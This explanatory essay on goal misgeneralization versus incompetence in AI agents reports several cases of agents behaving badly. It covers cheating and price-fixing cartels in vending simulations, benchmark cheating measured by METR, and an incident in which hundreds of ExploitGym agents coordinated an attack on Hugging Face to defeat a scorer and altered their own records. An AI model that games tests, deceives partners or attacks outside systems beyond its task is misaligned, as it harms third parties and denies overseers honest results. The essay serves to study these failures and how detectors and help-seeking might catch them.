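Later models keep a business going for much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the test lasts a full simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as having the highest average balance, at $11,182. The two versions' scores aren't comparable, but a model with that average is very unlikely to regularly stop running the business after three weeks.

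*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents in a harder simulation. Each agent managed 20 machines, one shared warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products for 180 simulated days. Orders took three days to arrive, and every visit to a machine cost money. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules, even with every model set to its highest reasoning effort.

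The rules presumably suited the problem because people who understood it had written them. The agents had to learn demand from their own sales, and Shi and colleagues found that they had trouble using this feedback to improve their policies. The agents also tried infeasible actions and managed their stock poorly. These are capability failures too, though less dramatic than an email to the FBI.

As the agents became better at business, their misconduct became more purposeful. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a lower quote from a competitor. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. This conduct was fairly consistent, unlike Sonnet's breakdown.

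Price-fixing is doubtful evidence of a wrong goal, because Vending-Bench's instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. An agent that fixes prices is competently following the instruction as written, but it ignores the designers' unstated limits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped these tactics and earned less. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes the model's restraint more to fear of bad consequences than to ethics. Since the conduct largely disappeared in one version and returned in the next, the unfamiliar setting can't be the whole cause, and something in the models' training must also have differed.

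### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer.

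| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It believed, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, so the largest figure probably reflects loopholes more than ability.

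When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether the model can do the task as intended. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that capability. Counting the attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

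Running the same tasks with the loopholes closed would help show whether the models could have done the work honestly. In Thaman's benchmark, closing some loopholes greatly reduced exploitation without lowering the success rate, so the models could often have done so. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A high rate of cheating in one set of tests therefore isn't a fixed property of the model.

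### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems and downloaded private code.

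Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble usually began with an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join these discussions.

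The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
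| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

By METR's account, about 60% of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because understanding the scorer and finding solutions would both have helped an agent pass without doing the task as intended. The agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting to communicate, and METR's account better explains why they kept going after that.

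The agents kept going because they believed a scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in a forbidden way. They attacked another company largely to learn how to defeat this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have submitted the flags.

In this incident, the agents therefore pursued an unintended goal competently but with a mistaken world model. Ngo and colleagues argued that a more accurate world model could make a wrong goal more harmful. Here, better information about the scorer would probably have let the agents cheat successfully and spared Hugging Face.

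When one approach failed, the agents tried others to reach the same goal. They tried to influence the grading, alter the records of their own actions, and replace the programs they were supposed to exploit. One leading coordinator seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once the attack produced nothing useful to it, although its record ends soon afterwards. In the corridor example, the same flexibility distinguished the planner seeking the green wall from the agent that had only stored "go right".

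Some agents crashed their own runs during experiments, and others confidently predicted events that never happened. One proposed a plan to the group, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered.

How consistent the agents' conduct looks depends on which agents one counts. Those that exchanged messages were a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Their decisions weren't independent, because they read one another's messages and took assignments from one another. The 90% figure therefore shows how readily agents joined a group that was already attacking, and can't be used to predict what one of them would have done alone.

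Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was "impossible, peers doing it" and continued. METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner. A few considered alerting a person, but none did. So most of these agents could represent what their designers wanted, but this rarely changed what they did.

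### Was the cheating rewarded?

If training rewarded cheating, the error lies in the reward, as it may have with InstructGPT's shoplifting advice, and the case isn't goal misgeneralization.

OpenAI's review of past training supports rewarded cheating as an explanation of the agents' main aim. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't supposed to see. It obtained and copied the original, and received a positive reward. Cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the research model, and attempts to probe systems outside the task also increased in at least one of them. Growing ability might partly explain these increases, but it less easily explains the direct examples of rewarded cheating.

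Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote an essay about the attack for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy offered the simpler explanation that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communication and concealment were useful for this. This fits the way the agents switched methods, but ExploitGym's instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness. An agent that knew this and looked for another route was pursuing a passing score rather than the task as instructed.

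Rewarded cheating explains the agents' cooperation less well. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for others, which an agent rewarded for its own score has little reason to do. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. This looks more like goal misgeneralization. Cooperating with other agents had gone together with doing the assigned task in training, but it no longer did on the message board, just as the coin was no longer at the wall in CoinRun.

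Even this part is mixed, because OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced the improvised channels as well. Some agents also made their sacrifices believing they had little left to lose, because they thought they had already disqualified themselves.

The agents' behavior also depended strongly on their surroundings. In a later test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

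A cleaner test would be to retrain an earlier version of the model without the episodes that rewarded cheating. If the new version still cheated on impossible tasks, those rewards would be a weaker explanation for the cheating. METR's investigation did not cover training, so the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and this work could take weeks or months.

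### What incident reports leave out

We can't tell from these cases how often either kind of failure occurs. The Hugging Face attack had a victim, and the outside investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. A vending agent that forgets to reorder drinks leaves only a small loss in the accounts. Vending-Bench was designed to record such mistakes, but a business using the same agent might never report one.

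Purposeful misconduct can also go unnoticed until it does damage. Agents in training at OpenAI had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May. In late June an alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the evaluation could continue. The full investigation followed the July attack, so a count of published incidents would have missed the earlier episodes.

Developers also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered, could redact non-public information, and had to approve METR's June post. METR stands by its conclusions in both the investigation and the post. Its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it sometimes described misconduct too charitably.

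A future fall in reported cases would also be hard to interpret. METR considers it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI was able to detect it. If later models showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to hide it.

Case reports are equally weak evidence of whether an agent was searching or acting from habit. One of the ExploitGym agents abandoned an experiment after estimating that it had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its submission and less than a 5% chance of helping, which looks like search. Many others joined whatever work was under way with little thought about whether it would help them, which looks more like habit. But most of these agents ran on the same model, and a written comparison may justify a choice without having caused it. To find out, researchers would need interventions like those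 on the Sokoban network, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it to researchers.

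## Which kind of failure is more dangerous

The most serious incident in the last section, the attack on Hugging Face, came from agents that were mostly competent. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps its skills while pursuing the wrong goal might be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use those skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. Their claim about bad states relies on a theorem about incomplete objectives.

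### Maximizing part of what someone wants

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants a machine to improve the world but can describe only part of what she cares about. The state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes, and her utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. The machine maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the machine reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

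In their example, a system ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, the users and designers eventually end up worse off overall than at the start.

A made-up version with two attributes shows how far utility can fall. Let $r$ be revenue and $w$ be well-being, with utility $U = r + w$ and the constraint $w \le 10 - r^2/10$. The machine maximizes only $r$.

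| Revenue | Highest possible well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 100 | −990 | −890 |

Until revenue reaches 5, each extra point of revenue reduces well-being by less than one point, so the machine does some good. After that, each extra point reduces well-being by more than one point, but the machine keeps increasing revenue because its objective doesn't include well-being.

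The theorem covers every proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with the ones it includes. The machine will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set for every $u$.) The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If well-being in the example couldn't go below 0, revenue would stop at 10 and total utility would return to its starting value of 10.

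The model also assumes that the machine eventually maximizes the proxy, and that nobody changes the proxy or turns the machine off. These are strong assumptions for present agents. The CoinRun agent has nothing more to gain once it reaches the end of the level, so the only harm from its wrong goal is a missed coin. A goal is much more dangerous if more is always better and the agent can keep finding ways to get more. The theorem holds for any method of optimization, but an amortized policy that stays close to its training behaviour may never reach the proxy's maximum.

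Even a smaller error in the objective than a missing attribute can be dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a proxy can lead to severe misalignment if it gives even a little reward for an intermediate step. Suppose that reaching the real goal gives a reward of 1,000 but then occupies the agent for 100,000 steps, an average of about 0.01 per step. If the proxy wrongly gives 50 for each step spent at the intermediate stage, the policy with the highest average reward stays there and never reaches the goal.

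A skilled agent can also work against the people who might correct it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an imagined assistant that learned to schedule its user's meetings in restaurants. When meeting there becomes a health risk, the assistant lies about how well a vaccine works so that the user will still go, and the user falls ill. A confused assistant might book the wrong restaurant, but it wouldn't lie persuasively to keep the booking.

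### Accidents can be just as final

An accident can kill someone even when the system has no wrong goal. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites the official investigation of a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian. The investigators found that one cause was the car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

Plaut also describes a decision problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that learns only by trying actions can't find out which is which until its choice is permanent. When choices are irreversible like this, a single aimless action can do as much harm as a long, competent plan.

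Incompetence may also be more common than pursuit of a wrong goal, but there is little evidence. Plaut reports that the CoinRun agent collects the coin in roughly 95% of runs by the end of training, so about 5% of runs fail even in familiar levels, where the wrong goal doesn't cause failures. Once someone moves the coin, the wrong goal probably causes most failures. Which kind is more common therefore depends on how often agents meet situations where their goal and the intended one require different actions, and nobody has measured this for agents in general use. Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models.

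A wrong goal seems harder to correct while the agent is acting. The agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment could observe its own penalties and still followed the misleading bot. Ngo and colleagues add that punishing misbehaviour may teach a policy to misbehave in subtler ways that go unnoticed. But incompetence can also persist through further training. KataGo kept losing rings of stones after nine rounds of training against that mistake. By contrast, adding a few training levels with moved coins greatly improved the CoinRun agent's goal.

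Mistakes also do more damage when many copies of a model make them at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.5% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about five copies fail each day, and people can deal with them one by one. If the failures all depend on one shared condition, such as a change to a website that every copy uses, all 1,000 may fail together on one day in 200. The average is five a day in both cases, but 1,000 failures at once could overwhelm the people responding.

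Random errors differ from run to run, but wrong goals and blind spots can both cause correlated failures. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals across several random seeds, so even agents trained separately can share one. Copies of a model also share its blind spots. Plaut cites a study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Installing the same network in a hundred new hospitals would repeat that weakness in each, with no wrong goal involved.

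### Expected harm per 1,000 tasks

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. It assumes that catching a failure prevents all of its harm.

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{failures} \times (1 - \text{share caught}) \times \text{harm of each}$$

| Per 1,000 tasks | Incoherent failure | Competent pursuit of a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5 | 0.1 |
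| Share caught in time | 90% | 50% |
| Harm of each uncaught failure | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | 5 |

With these numbers, wrong-goal failures do ten times as much total harm as incoherent ones, although they are fifty times as rare. The ranking reverses if each wrong-goal failure does less than 10 units of harm, if overseers catch more than 95% of wrong-goal failures, or if each incoherent failure does more than 10 units of harm, which is plausible for an agent that drives a car or deletes files. An average harm of 1 could also include rare severe failures, such as one with a harm of 100 among 99 harmless ones.

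Neither wrong goals nor incompetence is the more dangerous failure in general. If an agent has a narrow job and no way to gain more influence, a wrong goal can do only fairly limited harm, and ordinary incompetence is probably the larger problem. The case for worrying more about wrong goals gets stronger as agents become more capable and act for longer without supervision, because they could do more harm and people may catch a smaller share of their failures.

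### Detectors that miss a moved coin

Overseers can often see that an agent has failed when it crashes or walks in circles, but an agent that runs smoothly to the wrong place looks successful until somebody checks what it achieved. One safeguard is a novelty detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data so that the agent can stop or ask for help. Plaut reports that sophisticated detectors did poorly in CoinRun and did worse than a simple heuristic.

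The finding comes from a study by Pavel Czempin and colleagues (2026), which was under review and not yet public when Plaut described it. A 2024 paper by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues reports an earlier version of the project. In both, the CoinRun agent plays levels where the coin has been moved, and it can ask for help from an expert, a second agent that knows how to find the coin. The researchers compared rules for when to ask by the reward the agent earned under each for a given amount of help.

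In the newer study, two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks for help when its most likely action has a low probability. Under the other, called the "heuristic", it asks with the same small probability at every step. Two detectors that use more elaborate methods did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. One of them, SVDD, fits the smallest possible sphere around the training observations and measures how far a new observation is from the sphere's centre.

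The heuristic works because the longer the agent spends in a level, the more likely it is to have asked for help. Once it asks, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level. If the agent asks with a probability of 1% at each step, it has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and an 87% chance after 200. It therefore rarely asks in levels that it finishes quickly, and usually asks in those where it is stuck at the wall without a coin.

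Plaut points out that this rule depends on the wall being harmless. If reaching the wall killed the agent, a rule triggered by delay would usually act too late. He proposes making the wall deadly in CoinRun to test detectors properly, and he describes the success of every method so far as moderate at best.

The two versions of the study differ on one result. In the 2024 version, asking for help at random steps clearly beat the rules based on the agent's action probabilities, including the one that did well in 2026. The expert in the 2024 version supplied only one action at a time before handing back control, which may explain the difference, because an agent that asks only at the wall gains little from a single step of advice.

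Trinh's team also investigated why the detectors missed the coin. They trained two programs on the changed levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. With the program that received the screen image, the agent asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the program that received only the agent's internal features, the agent asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Both programs did far better than the other methods, so those methods have a lot of room for improvement, but a developer can't normally train on a shift that hasn't happened yet. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the realistic case, in which the agent never interacts with an expert during training.

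Detectors may not do better when the whole scene is different than when the change is as small as a moved coin. In *SABRE* (2026), a detector called MCM scored 97.7 at recognising unfamiliar images in a test with photographs of nature, but 31.2, which is below chance, in a test with images of human tissue. It rated familiar tissue as stranger than the real outliers. Other detectors still worked on tissue, but the best one differed between domains, so a developer who has to choose before seeing the new data may pick one that works poorly on it.

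False alarms are also a problem. In the invented example, a wrong-goal failure happens once in 10,000 tasks. A detector that catches half of these failures and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary tasks would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each failure it caught, and few supervisors would keep reading them.

### Why the remedies differ

More computation and better world models help correct incompetence, but as Ngo and colleagues argued, they can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. In the ranking example, a weak system that can raise revenue only to 5 leaves total utility at 12.5, while a stronger one that raises revenue to 20 leaves total utility at −10. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting how strongly a system optimizes.

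Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies. The first is to have the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the designers would then have to protect things they never thought to mention. The second is to update the objective regularly. If the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can keep choosing the attributes that matter most at the time, and each update improves the outcome. In the invented example, they would step in at a revenue of 5. This remedy also requires the machine to let people step in, which a competent agent with a wrong goal might not do.

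Some remedies may reduce both kinds of failure. Zhao argues that a planner that rejects impossible targets will act more competently and adopt fewer wrong goals. This seems right for wrong targets that the agent can't reach, but the wall in CoinRun is easy to reach, so the planner would not reject it.

Asking for help or stopping is more general, because it can interrupt an agent whether it is confused or heading confidently for the wrong place. It is also the only option when the training data don't contain the answer. In Plaut's example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop now finds a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it has to get that information from someone else.

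Plaut and colleagues proved that this approach can work even when mistakes are irreparable. Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks a mentor in unfamiliar ones. Over time, the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero, and so does the average reward it loses compared with the mentor. A second result covers an agent that has no mentor but can fall back on a safe policy, such as doing nothing. Both proofs assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is, and the experiments in CoinRun suggest that this measurement is the hard part in practice.

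Language models can show some of this caution when told to. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), whose work Plaut summarises, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Telling the models to quit whenever they couldn't rule out negative consequences raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The researchers hadn't yet compared these instructions with a general reminder to be safe, so the option of quitting may not have caused the improvement.

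An agent that notices its goal is ambiguous may still not run a test or ask. Some people are reassured that an agent clever enough to be very dangerous should also notice such ambiguity, but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends his approach for training, where developers would try to produce an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. He doesn't expect it to catch an agent that has already settled on the wrong objective.
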